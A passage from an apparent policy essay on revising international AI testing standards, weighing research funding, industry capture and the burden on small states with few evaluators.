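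But permanence discourages research, because few people will fund studies of a question that everyone regards as closed. McCray and colleagues point out that Congress increased funding for research on airborne particles, and that EPA directed the work toward the coming reviews. Regular revision could bring similar funding and direction to the science of AI testing, which badly needs both.

The risk of capture is harder to address. Each revision gives interested parties another chance to influence the text, and those with the most technical staff can attend every time. McCray and colleagues speculate that this may be why public-interest groups have not campaigned for more frequent reviews. The imbalance is larger in AI because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into the companies that build them. Hassabis wants the body to consult those companies when it develops its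 first tests, and it is hard to see who else could help at the start. Separating the people who judge the evidence from those who choose the rule would reduce the danger, and so would paying both groups with money that companies can't withdraw, but neither would create more independent experts.

Smaller states have the same problem and fewer people to handle it. If a regulator has one AI specialist, and each quarterly update takes that person three weeks to check, checking takes 12 weeks a year that the specialist can't spend on inspections. The regulator will probably start accepting updates without reading them. A longer comment period would help only if the country could also run the tests, which takes computing power that many countries don't have. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips and stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in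 the Global South.

Slow procedures don't protect these countries very well either. The United States and Britain have their own evaluators, who can ignore an outdated international test and run a better one. A country without evaluators depends much more on the published standard and has nothing else to use when that standard is two years behind.
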